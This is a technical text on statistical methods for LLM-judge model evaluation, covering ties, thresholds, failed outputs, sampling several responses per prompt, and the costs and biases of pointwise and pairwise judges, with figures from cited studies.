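Two responses can tie because they are equally good or because of how the evaluator measured them. Coarse scoring often causes ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs of similar responses tied, while the reference scores tied on 16.1% of them.

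Landesberg then compared the judge's separate scores for the two responses in 7,000 pairs with its verdicts when shown both together. The scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while the verdicts were ties on only 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference favoured one response. When shown both responses, the judge chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so most of these ties came from the scoring scale and not from an inability to tell the responses apart.

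Ties of this kind pull the half-credit win rate towards 50%. If A would win 70% of pairs under a fine-grained judge, and a coarse scale turned 60% of the pairs into ties at random, the half-credit rate would fall to 58%. Dropping the ties would still give 70%, which is the best argument for dropping them. A judge that draws finer distinctions is a better remedy, though, because real ties are not random. Lee found that they were concentrated in comparisons where neither model had much of a lead, so dropping them is likely to exaggerate the difference.

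The judge's instructions can also create ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested instructions that tell judges to ignore citations and other signs of authority. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. GPT-5.5 always chose the complete answer under ordinary instructions, but under the strictest ones it did so in only 2% of cases and called nearly all the rest ties. If model A had written all the complete answers, changing only the judge's instructions would have lowered its half-credit win rate from 100% to about 51%.

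Zhao and colleagues meant the strictest instructions as a stress test, but milder ones had some of the same effect. When the instructions told judges to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 28.5% of these pairs ties, and DeepSeek V4-Flash called 21.0% ties. The judges still picked the right answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so a simple accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

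Some of the judges' ties in the study were justified. A tie was the correct verdict on pairs that differed only in their citations. On another set, the differences were so slight that people mostly called ties too, so the judges' ties were a reasonable sign of uncertainty. An evaluator can check for mistaken ties by giving the judge pairs in which people have already agreed that one response is better.

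Presentation order can also produce ties. Evaluators who show a pairwise judge each pair in both orders combine the two verdicts in different ways. *LaoBench* averages them. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) counts a win only if the same model wins in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. If each order has a different winner, both rules give model A one half. If A wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it three quarters and the stricter rule gives it one half. The 2025 paper also reports results from two judges, where a win needs four favourable verdicts, so ties are even more likely.

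*Before the Action* (2026) also averages the two orders, but its judge chooses among five verdicts. A significantly better response earns 1, a slightly better one earns 0.75, and a tie earns 0.5. A model that was slightly better in every comparison would score 75% despite winning them all. The average combines how often a model wins with how clearly it wins, so it does not estimate the chance of winning.

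If two responses are word for word the same, the evaluator can record a tie without running the judge, since any preference between them could only reflect the judge's bias or inconsistency. Such ties are more common when the two models sample with the same random numbers.

Rounding also creates ties. Yu and colleagues rounded every result to three decimals before comparing systems, because the rival systems' published results were no more precise. After rounding, 4 of 168 pairs tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on another, so the convention for counting ties made little difference. They had also excluded a task on which leaked answers let five of the seven entries get a perfect score. Including it would have added ten more ties, and strict counting would have given neither system credit for any of them.

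### Thresholds for a meaningful difference

Unlike coarse scales, reward models produce scores with many decimal places, so a response can win by 0.001, a difference no user would notice. An evaluator can require a minimum difference and count anything smaller as a tie. Medical statisticians do this too. *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis* (Deltuvaite-Thomas, De Backer and colleagues, 2023) calls the minimum a threshold of clinical relevance.

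The threshold can change which model is ahead. These are the results for the four responses from each model at the start of this section:

| Minimum difference | A wins | Ties | A loses | Half-credit win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 4 | 4 | 62.5% |
| 2 points | 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 points | 1 | 12 | 3 | 43.75% |

Most of A's wins are narrow, while all of its losses come from the response that scored 3 and are by two points or more. Raising the threshold therefore removes the narrow wins first. The evaluator should fix the threshold before the comparison begins, to avoid choosing one that gives the preferred result. A sensible minimum is how much the judge's score typically changes when it scores the same response again.

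A high threshold also discards information. In simulated trials of a treatment for a rare childhood disease, Deltuvaite-Thomas and colleagues found that high thresholds turned most pairs into ties and left too few wins and losses to detect the treatment's effect reliably.

Rounding the scores is a poor substitute for a threshold. Rounded to whole numbers, 6.49 and 6.51 become 6 and 7, so a tiny difference counts as a win, while 6.51 and 7.49 both become 7 and tie. With a threshold, however, the shortcut with ranks no longer works, and the evaluator has to compare the pairs directly. If the minimum difference is two points, for example, 5 ties with 6 and 6 ties with 7, but 7 beats 5, and no single set of ranks can represent all three results.

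### Refusals, failed outputs and "both bad"

A model may refuse a request, stop halfway or return nothing. Leaving these cases out can hide a serious weakness. Suppose model A returns an empty response 10% of the time and wins 52% of the remaining comparisons, with no ties. Its win rate is 52% if the evaluator leaves out the empty responses, but 46.8% if they count as losses.

If the model produced an empty response, it should lose to any usable one. If the response is empty because the evaluator's network connection failed, the evaluator should send the request again. A refusal should go to the judge like any other response. It will usually lose when the request is harmless, but it may be the better response to a dangerous request, and an automatic loss would penalise the more careful model.

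*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, reports failures separately. Its five systems delivered between 94.5% and 100% of the requested videos, and the main ranking uses only the 350 of 380 tasks for which all five delivered a video. The system that delivered every video came last. Counting missing videos as losses did not change the order, nor did excluding pairs for which the judge's verdict depended on presentation order. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on these choices, but two closely matched systems could easily change places.

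*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a platform on which people compare AI agents that operate a computer. A user can choose either agent, call a tie, mark both results as unacceptable or decline to judge. The platform records "both unacceptable" under its own label but counts it as a tie in the ratings, because that verdict expresses no preference. It excludes from the ratings any comparison where the user declines to judge or an outage stops one agent from running, and publishes the number excluded.

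This seems a good solution. Counting a tie as half a win for each model is fair for the comparison, but the win rate doesn't show whether both models did well or both failed. The separate label keeps that information, which a developer needs if, for example, 40% of comparisons end in ties.

When a judge's output is unreadable, *LaoBench* queries the judge again and records a tie if the second output is also unreadable. The stated aim is to avoid bias, but the added ties pull the win rate towards 50%, and more so the more often the judge fails. It is better to keep retrying the judge, or to leave the verdict out and report how many are missing. If the judge fails mostly on one model's responses, perhaps because they are very long, the evaluator should fix the judge before trusting the result.

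### What to report

The most useful report gives the shares of wins, ties and losses separately, each averaged over the prompts. For a single headline figure, counting each tie as half a win is best, because it treats both models alike and includes every comparison. The evaluator should name the convention next to the figure and state any threshold. The evaluator should also list separately the ties from conflicting verdicts, the ties between two bad responses, failed outputs and missing verdicts.

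Readers can work out any other measure from the shares of wins, ties and losses. *ORAV* publishes full counts for each pair of systems. Against Seedance-2.0, Seedance-2.5 won 170 times, lost 120 times and tied 37 times. Seedance-2.5's win rate is therefore 57.6% with half credit for ties, 52.0% under strict counting, 58.6% with ties dropped and 63.3% as wins or ties. Readers could not work out the other three rates from the 57.6% alone, because a system that won 57.6% of its comparisons and lost the rest would have the same half-credit rate as one that won 15.2%, tied 84.8% and never lost.

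## What one output per prompt misses in judge-based benchmarks

Three widely used benchmarks for open-ended work, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and Arena, collect one response per model to each prompt. Their overall win rates can be quite accurate. But a model that wins 60% of comparisons might be slightly more likely to win on every prompt, or it might always win on some prompts and always lose on the rest. We can't distinguish these cases with only one response per prompt.

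### How the three benchmarks work

AlpacaEval, released in 2023, has 805 prompts taken from several older datasets. The model under evaluation answers each prompt once. The current version compares these answers with stored responses from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which come with the benchmark and are the same for every model on the leaderboard.

GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It compares each pair of responses once, with the two in random order. The score is the judge's probability of preferring the evaluated model's response, so a slight preference might count as 0.6 of a win. Two identical responses get one half each. The win rate is the average score over the 805 prompts. Using probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling a verdict, but the win rate still depends on which responses were sampled.

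The judge tends to prefer longer responses. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own stored responses fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a formula to the judge's preferences:

probability of preferring the model = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ)

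The logistic function turns log-odds into a probability. θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and Δ is how much longer its response is than the baseline's. The formula divides Δ by its standard deviation, s, and applies tanh so that the effect of extra length levels off. γₓ is how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the model's chances. The length-controlled win rate sets the length term to zero and averages logistic(θ + ψ · γₓ) over the prompts. This estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of equal length. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions.

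The benchmark has changed little since. In mid-2026 the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running evaluations, still listed the 805 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and default judge. EvalScope reports only the uncorrected win rate.

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) started from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Arena. They had a language model score each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, then took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The original version compares each model's 500 responses with stored responses from an early GPT-4. The judge writes its own solution first, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale, where a large loss counts more than a small one. It sees every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments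 per model.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people type any prompt and receive responses from two anonymous models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Users vote for one model, call a tie or mark both as bad, and can continue the conversation before deciding. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, or roughly 8,000 per model. The site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the votes. Arena later added a ranking that corrects for length and style, in which GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

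| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard (2024) | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805, fixed | 500, fixed | Whatever users type |
| Responses per model per prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent | Stored GPT-4 Turbo responses | Stored GPT-4 responses | Another anonymous model |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro | The user |
| Presentation | One random order | Both orders | Side by side, once |
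| Verdict | Probability from 0 to 1 | Five-point scale | Either model, tie or both bad |
| Result | Average, with or without length control | Win rate against the baseline | Bradley–Terry score |

### What their win rates leave unknown

All three benchmarks estimate a model's average performance over many prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard estimate how often a judge would prefer the model to one opponent, and Arena's scores summarise results against many opponents.

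AlpacaEval publishes a standard error with each win rate, calculated from how much the scores vary across the 805 prompts. With only one response per prompt, this standard error includes both within-prompt and between-prompt noise, and the two can't be separated. The maintainers rerun some of the top models to verify their results, and warn that the new win rate may differ slightly because of sampling. They do this only once per model, so each win rate on the leaderboard is still based on one response per prompt.

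The stored baseline also makes it hard to estimate win probabilities on individual prompts. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo answers a certain prompt badly 30% of the time, and model A always beats the bad answers and never the good ones. A's win probability on this prompt is 30%. But against a single stored response, A wins either always or never, no matter how many responses are sampled from A. To estimate the win probability, the evaluator needs to sample new responses from both models.

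The length-control formula does not solve this problem, because its win probability for one model on one prompt, logistic(θ + ψ · γₓ), comes largely from how other models did. Dubois and colleagues estimate each prompt's difficulty from the results of all the models on the leaderboard, each of which answered once. If the baseline's stored response is unusually poor, most models beat it, and the formula underestimates the baseline on that prompt.

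On Arena, users write their own prompts, so most prompts get one response from each of two models and one vote. A single vote is not enough to estimate the probability that one model beats the other on that prompt. Arena's strength is its wide variety of prompts, which makes it suitable for estimating average win rates over real use.

### Greedy and sampled responses compared

A benchmark with one response per prompt can use either a greedy or a sampled response. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, tested how much this choice matters. They ran seven main models on seven benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and many times with sampling at temperature 1. They sampled 16 responses per prompt for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench (1,024 difficult requests from real users) and MixEval (4,000 questions with known answers). They sampled 32 for MMLU-Redux (3,000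 multiple-choice questions) and 128 for HumanEval and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems).

They scored each set of samples as a separate run, so AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each gave 16 win rates per model. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled:

| Model | AlpacaEval: greedy | Sampled mean | Standard deviation | Arena-Hard: greedy | Sampled mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
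| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.6 | 50.1 | 0.76 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 1.31 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 34.9 | 35.0 | 0.99 | 42.8 | 40.9 | 1.82 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 23.1 | 24.1 | 0.91 | 32.8 | 27.0 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.8 | 29.2 | 0.88 | 23.5 | 18.4 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 19.1 | 2.51 | 23.7 | 16.1 | 0.87 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 17.5 | 18.0 | 0.91 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.4 | 13.0 | 1.02 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 0.57 |

Greedy decoding gave a higher win rate than sampling on Arena-Hard, while sampling did slightly better on AlpacaEval, with Mistral-7B the only exception on each benchmark. Song and colleagues suggest that the type of prompt explains the difference. More than half of Arena-Hard's prompts involve coding, where one wrong token can ruin a response, while about half of AlpacaEval's are fairly simple requests for information. They say they do not know the underlying reason.

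Qwen2-7B's score on Arena-Hard drops from 23.7% with greedy decoding to 16.1% with sampling, which is far too large a difference to be chance when the standard deviation between sampled runs is 0.87 points. The drop also changes the ranking, moving Qwen2-7B from just ahead of Llama-3-8B to 2.3 points behind it. The same two models change places on WildBench, where Qwen2-7B leads by 32.7 to 29.6 with greedy decoding and trails by 23.8 to 26.2 with sampling. Yi-1.5-6B and Mistral-7B also swap places on Arena-Hard, but the differences are too small, given the noise, to be sure of the swap.

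Song and colleagues measured the agreement between greedy and sampled rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. It was 0.916 for AlpacaEval and 0.872 for Arena-Hard, so roughly 4% and 6% of the pairs changed order. On GSM8K, τ was 0.714, so about one pair in seven changed order.

The standard deviations suggest that benchmarks can rank models fairly reliably with one sampled response per prompt. If Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B each had a single sampled run on Arena-Hard, the difference between their win rates would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Llama-3-8B leads by 2.3 points on average, so it would come out ahead about 98% of the time. A greedy comparison would put Qwen2-7B ahead every time, which is the wrong ranking for users who get sampled responses.

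A single sampled run is less reliable when the models' average win rates are closer or when one model's win rate varies more between runs. Across 16 runs on AlpacaEval, Qwen2-7B's win rate varied by 8.6 points. Its average was 1.1 points higher than Yi-1.5-6B's, but with one sampled run each, Yi-1.5-6B would come out ahead about a third of the time. These figures slightly understate the noise because the official scripts that Song and colleagues used compare every run with the same stored baseline responses.

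Llama-3-8B's average win rate on AlpacaEval was 29.2%, but it rose to 41.2% when only the best of its 16 responses to each prompt was counted. The model therefore wrote noticeably better and worse responses to the same prompts, and a benchmark with one response per prompt can't measure that difference.

One GSM8K problem shows how misleading a single greedy response can be. A boy's ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and the problem asks how many he can miss before the cost per class he attends exceeds $10. The answer is four, because he has to attend at least six. Qwen2-7B's greedy response gave the right answer, but 89% of its 128 sampled responses were wrong. The greedy response was also right only by luck, since it subtracted the $6 cost of each class from $10 and treated the difference as a number of classes.

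The size of the greedy advantage depends on the settings. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three mathematics and knowledge benchmarks. They sampled six responses per question at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, which is less random than Song and colleagues' setting. Greedy accuracy was at most 2.8 percentage points above the sampled average, but it was higher than the best of the six sampled runs in half of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Both studies used mostly small models, so their exact gaps may not apply to the leading models of 2026. An evaluator can measure the gap for any model that still offers greedy decoding by running the benchmark both ways.

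### Two ways to reach 60%

A perfectly accurate overall win rate can still describe very different situations. Suppose A has a 60% win rate against B over 100 prompts. In an even case, A has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt. In a split case, A always wins on 60 of the prompts and always loses on the other 40.

| | Even: 60% on every prompt | Split: certain wins on 60 prompts |
|---|---|---|
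| A's wins in one run | About 60, standard deviation 4.9 | Exactly 60 |
| Prompts with the same winner in a second run | About 52 | 100 |
| Prompts where A wins at least 75% of the time | 0 | 60 |
| Chance of the better response if users pick the right model for each prompt | 60% | 100% |

With one response per prompt, both cases can produce the same record of 60 wins and 40 losses. The usual standard error is also the same, because it depends only on those 100 results.

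In the split case, a company could send each type of prompt to the model that handles it better, and A's developers could study the 40 prompts where it always loses to look for a common weakness. In the even case, choosing between the models prompt by prompt gains nothing. The 40 losses in one run are mostly different from the 40 in the next, so any pattern developers found in them would be due to chance.

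The two cases also affect users differently. In the even case, every user has a 40% chance of getting the worse response from A on any prompt. In the split case, a user who sends only the 40 bad prompts gets the worse response every time.

A second run on the same prompts, with fresh responses from both models, is enough to tell these cases apart. If w is A's overall win rate and d is the share of prompts on which the two runs have different winners, then, leaving ties aside:

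variance of the win probabilities across prompts = w(1 − w) − d/2

This works because the winner on a prompt with win probability p changes between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). In the even case, d is 0.48, so the variance is 0.24 − 0.48/2 = 0. In the split case, d is 0 and the variance is 0.24, the highest possible for a win rate of 60%. If the winner changed on 20 of the 100 prompts, the variance would be 0.14, a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. The evaluator would then know that the win probabilities differ greatly between prompts, but would need more responses to find out which prompts each model tends to win.

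### An example with fifty responses per prompt

Real comparisons fall between these extremes. Longjohn and colleagues measured the spread when comparing GPT-4o mini (model A) with GPT-4.1 nano (model B). With greedy decoding, A won on 41 of the 80 MT-Bench prompts. The researchers then sampled up to 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge which model's response was better.

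A's average win probability was most likely between 51% and 53%, which agrees with the greedy result. But A was estimated to have at least a 75% chance of winning on 23 of the prompts. If that is right, A's average on the other 57 is at most about 43%, so B is the better choice on many of them. Someone who saw only the overall figure would probably think the two models were interchangeable.

Longjohn and colleagues used a Bayesian method. For each prompt, they started by treating every win probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After A has won r out of n comparisons, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r) distribution, which becomes narrower as n grows. This formula gives the probability that A's true win probability on a prompt is above 75%:

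| A's results on the prompt | Probability that its win probability is above 75% |
|---|---|
| None yet | 25% |
| 1 win out of 1 | 44% |
| 8 wins out of 10 | 54% |
| 40 wins out of 50 | 76% |

The sum of these probabilities over all prompts is the expected number of prompts above the threshold. Winning the only comparison on a prompt is weak evidence, since a model with a true win probability of 50% on that prompt would do so half the time.

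If the 41 wins and 39 losses had come from one sampled response per prompt, the same method would give an expected count of about 20. The closeness to 23 is a coincidence, because the method would give about 20 for any set of 41 wins and 39 losses, even if A had a 51% chance of winning on every prompt and the true count was zero. The 20 comes from the starting assumption that all win probabilities are equally plausible, and replacing that assumption with evidence requires repeated responses to each prompt.

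The paper does not say how the researchers paired A's responses with B's. Their formula assumes one independent result per draw, which suggests they matched the responses one to one. Pairing each of A's fifty responses with each of B's would give 2,500 comparisons, but the formula would not suit these because many of them share a response and so are not independent.

The paper also doesn't report whether the judge was given the responses in both orders. If A's response always came first, a judge biased toward the first response could have raised some of the win probabilities. The judge's instructions allowed ties, but the formula includes only wins and non-wins. If the researchers counted ties as non-wins, their figure is a strict win rate, and 50% is not the break-even point. The interval from 51% to 53% also treats the 80 prompts as fixed, and it would have to be wider to cover other prompts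 of the same kind.

None of this is likely to overturn the main finding, because prompts do differ and a count of 23 is far from zero, but the exact number may be off.

### The same problem with refusals

In a second study, Longjohn and colleagues counted how often GPT-4o mini refused harmful requests. They used 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of requests a model should generally decline, such as one for a sexist email about a colleague. Each prompt also told the model to begin with a sentence agreeing to help.

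With greedy decoding, the model refused 98 of the 100 prompts. With 50 sampled responses per prompt, it refused an estimated 94 prompts more than 95% of the time. So about four prompts that passed the greedy test have at least a 5% chance of getting a harmful response. At least one prompt hardly ever got a refusal.

If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, a test of the single greedy output records the prompt as safe, but someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one response that complies.

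It takes many responses to establish that a model's refusal rate is very high. Longjohn and colleagues assumed beforehand that rates close to 0 or 1 were more likely than those in between. Even with that assumption, if a model refuses ten times out of ten, the probability that its true refusal rate is above 95% is only about 69%. If it refuses fifty times out of fifty, the probability rises to about 98%.

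### Spending extra responses where they help most

Drawing 50 responses to every prompt is wasteful if the result for some prompts is clear after ten. Longjohn and colleagues therefore tested a method that chooses the next prompt based on the results so far.

For each prompt, the method tracks g, the probability that A's win probability is above 75%. The uncertainty the prompt adds to the total count is g(1 − g), which is largest when g is one half and close to zero when the answer is nearly certain. Before each new comparison, the method calculates how much one more result on each prompt would reduce this uncertainty on average, then picks the prompt with the largest reduction. It picks a prompt on which A has won 37 out of 50 more often than one on which A has won 25 out of 50, where A's win probability is almost certainly below 75%.

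The researchers simulated this 1,000 times, drawing from a stored pool of 100 judged results per prompt. The method's estimate of the count settled after an average of about 35 responses per prompt. When they went through the prompts in order, the estimate was still falling after 50. A variant called Thompson sampling, which adds some randomness to the choice of prompt, did almost as well as the original method.

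The method gave no clear benefit in the refusal study. The model refused nearly all the prompts almost every time, so most of them needed the same careful checking and few were easy enough to skip.

This method is designed to count the prompts above a threshold. It samples extra responses for borderline prompts, which do not necessarily add the most uncertainty to the overall win rate. The evaluator still has to average within each prompt before averaging over prompts.

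### The case for one response per prompt

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to collect one response per prompt, most obviously cost. AlpacaEval costs less than $10 per model and takes about three minutes. Li and colleagues estimate that Arena-Hard costs about $20 for its 1,000 judgments. With ten responses per prompt from each model, judging every cross-pair in both orders would take 100,000 judgments and cost about $2,000 at the same price, or $200 with matched pairs. A developer who tests a new version of a model every day may not want to pay even $200 each time.

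The overall win rate from sampled responses is correct on average, as long as the settings match those of the deployed product. Song and colleagues' results suggest that with 500 to 800 prompts, sampling noise is often only about one percentage point.

If only the overall win rate matters, extra prompts are usually a better use of money than extra responses. With a budget of 1,000 comparisons, an evaluator could use 1,000 prompts once or 100 prompts ten times. Using more prompts reduces both within-prompt and between-prompt noise, while repeating the same 100 reduces only within-prompt noise. In the split case, nine extra responses per prompt would add no information. New prompts can also be cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that scoring all 200,000 candidate prompts for Arena-Hard cost about $500.

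This argument is weaker when more prompts are hard to find. A hospital with 60 carefully written test cases cannot easily get 600, and it may care about those 60 in particular.

When models differ greatly in quality, one response per prompt is more than enough to rank them. In an analysis of AlpacaEval's first version, 150 of the 805 prompts were enough to find a statistically significant difference between the models in 74 of 78 pairs, but those models ranged from early research systems to GPT-4. The benchmark's maintainers advise against using it alone for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

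Stored responses help make a win rate reproducible, whether there is one response per prompt or ten. AlpacaEval, for example, asks contributors to submit their model's responses and the judge's verdicts, so anyone can recompute a win rate exactly. This weakens another common argument for single outputs, especially greedy ones, which is that they are reproducible. Without stored responses, even greedy decoding can produce different text depending on server load and hardware.

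It makes sense to test greedy responses when users will get them. A company that extracts dates from contracts at temperature zero doesn't need to know how the model behaves at temperature 1. Small variations between runs may still matter, but a few repeated requests are enough to check for them. For a chatbot that samples its responses, Qwen2-7B's results show that a greedy win rate can be several points off.

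Before sampling fifty responses per prompt, evaluators can repeat a normal sampled run, with one response per prompt, using fresh responses from both models. On 500 prompts, this would add about $20 in judging costs at Arena-Hard's prices. The share of prompts on which the winner changes would show whether the overall win rate is closer to the even case or the split one, and whether it is worth sampling more.

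## Choosing a judge: scores for responses or verdicts on pairs

An evaluator who has sampled several responses per prompt can decide each cross-pair with a pointwise judge's scores or a pairwise judge's verdict. The choice affects the cost, the number of ties and the biases in the win rate.

### What each method costs

With N responses from each model, scoring takes 2N judge calls per prompt, and every comparison after that is free. Pairwise verdicts take N × N calls, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For 500 prompts, the totals are:

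| Responses per model per prompt | Scores | Verdicts in one order | Verdicts in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |

A pairwise call also costs more, because the judge reads two responses instead of one. In Landesberg's small test with two OpenAI judges, a pairwise call used about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens as a scoring call. At that rate, the 64,000 verdicts would cost 11 to 13 times as much as the 8,000 scores.

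Judging matched pairs in both orders takes 2N calls per prompt, the same as scoring every response. With eight responses per model and a budget of 8,000 calls, an evaluator can cover 500 prompts and either score every response, then use the scores to compare 32,000 cross-pairs, or get verdicts on 4,000 matched pairs.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight "typed decision models" as pairwise judges. These models return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. They cost 37 times less than ordinary language-model judges from 2026, so 64,000 of their verdicts would cost about as much as 1,700 ordinary ones. But they were easy to mislead. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

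### What scores lose

Coarse scores create ties. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed 480 responses that GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, had scored from 0 to 1, and found that 61% of them had received exactly 0.85.

A finer scale doesn't always reduce ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties fell from 35% of pairs to 24% with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, but rose from 17% to 20% with GPT-4o. A judge may use only a few round numbers even when 99 scores are available.

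The same score may also mean different things for different responses. Yagubyan had two judges score each response 50 times on a 10-point scale, and the scores for a single response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The difference between two responses' scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, so a response that deserves half a point more than another gets the higher score only about 72% of the time.

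An error in a score also affects more pairs than an error in a verdict. With eight responses per model, each score counts in eight of the 64 cross-pairs, so one badly inflated score can turn eight losses into wins, while a wrong verdict affects only one pair.

### When scores and verdicts conflict

The same judge can give one response the higher score and then prefer the other in a direct comparison. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on about 10,800 pairs of responses to prompts from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They counted a conflict whenever the two methods gave different results, including when one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner.

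*TrustJudge* compares three ways of scoring a response. In the ordinary method, the judge gives a whole number from 1 to 5. An earlier method called G-Eval weights each possible score by the probability that the judge would give it, then adds them up. The paper's own method asks the judge for a score out of 100, makes the probabilities of the possible scores sum to 1, uses them to compute a weighted average, and converts that average back to the five-point scale.

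| Judge | Conflicts with whole-number scores | With G-Eval | With *TrustJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging over the judge's possible scores, which G-Eval already did. Part of it also comes from how the improvement is measured. Averages such as 3.87 and 3.91 rarely tie, so cases where the scores tie but the verdict picks a winner mostly disappear, even if the averages rank the responses wrongly.

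Even with the best method, GPT-4o's scores and verdicts conflicted on more than a fifth of pairs. These conflicts may cancel out over many prompts, but if they mostly favour one model, scores and verdicts will give different win rates.

### Averaging over the judge's possible scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested averaging against labelled preferences, which shows whether it makes the judge more accurate as well as more consistent. Suppose a judge's probabilities for two responses are as follows:

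| | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Most likely score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's response | 5% | 60% | 35% | 7 | 7.3 |
| B's response | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7 | 6.8 |

Taking the most likely score gives a tie, while averaging the scores puts A ahead. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, task and method. On RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3% when neither judge wrote out its reasoning first.

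Another option is to treat the two distributions like two sets of responses and compare every possible score for A with every possible score for B. In the example, A's score is higher with probability 49.5%, equal with probability 41% and lower with probability 9.5%. Counting ties as half a win, A gets 0.70 of a win, whereas comparing averages gives it a full win however small its lead. GPT-4o was almost as accurate with this method, at 87.8%.

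Averaging over a judge's score distribution helps less if the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, because the reasoning concentrates the distribution on one score. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, written reasoning cut the distribution's standard deviation from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Scoring without written reasoning was more accurate in 30 of the 40 cases that used averages. These judges date from 2024, and many newer models reason before every answer, so an evaluator may not be able to get scores without reasoning.

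Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, but an evaluator can instead ask the judge for several scores per response and average them. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response, the share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%. But the judge's accuracy at picking the best of four responses rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, and five scores per response would raise the number of calls from 8,000 to 40,000.

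### Position bias

Pairwise judges can favour a response because of where it appears. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%.

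A judge can also favour the second position. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one.

Position bias varies widely between judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. But an evaluator who needs 64,000 verdicts may be tempted to use an older or smaller judge, which could have more position bias.

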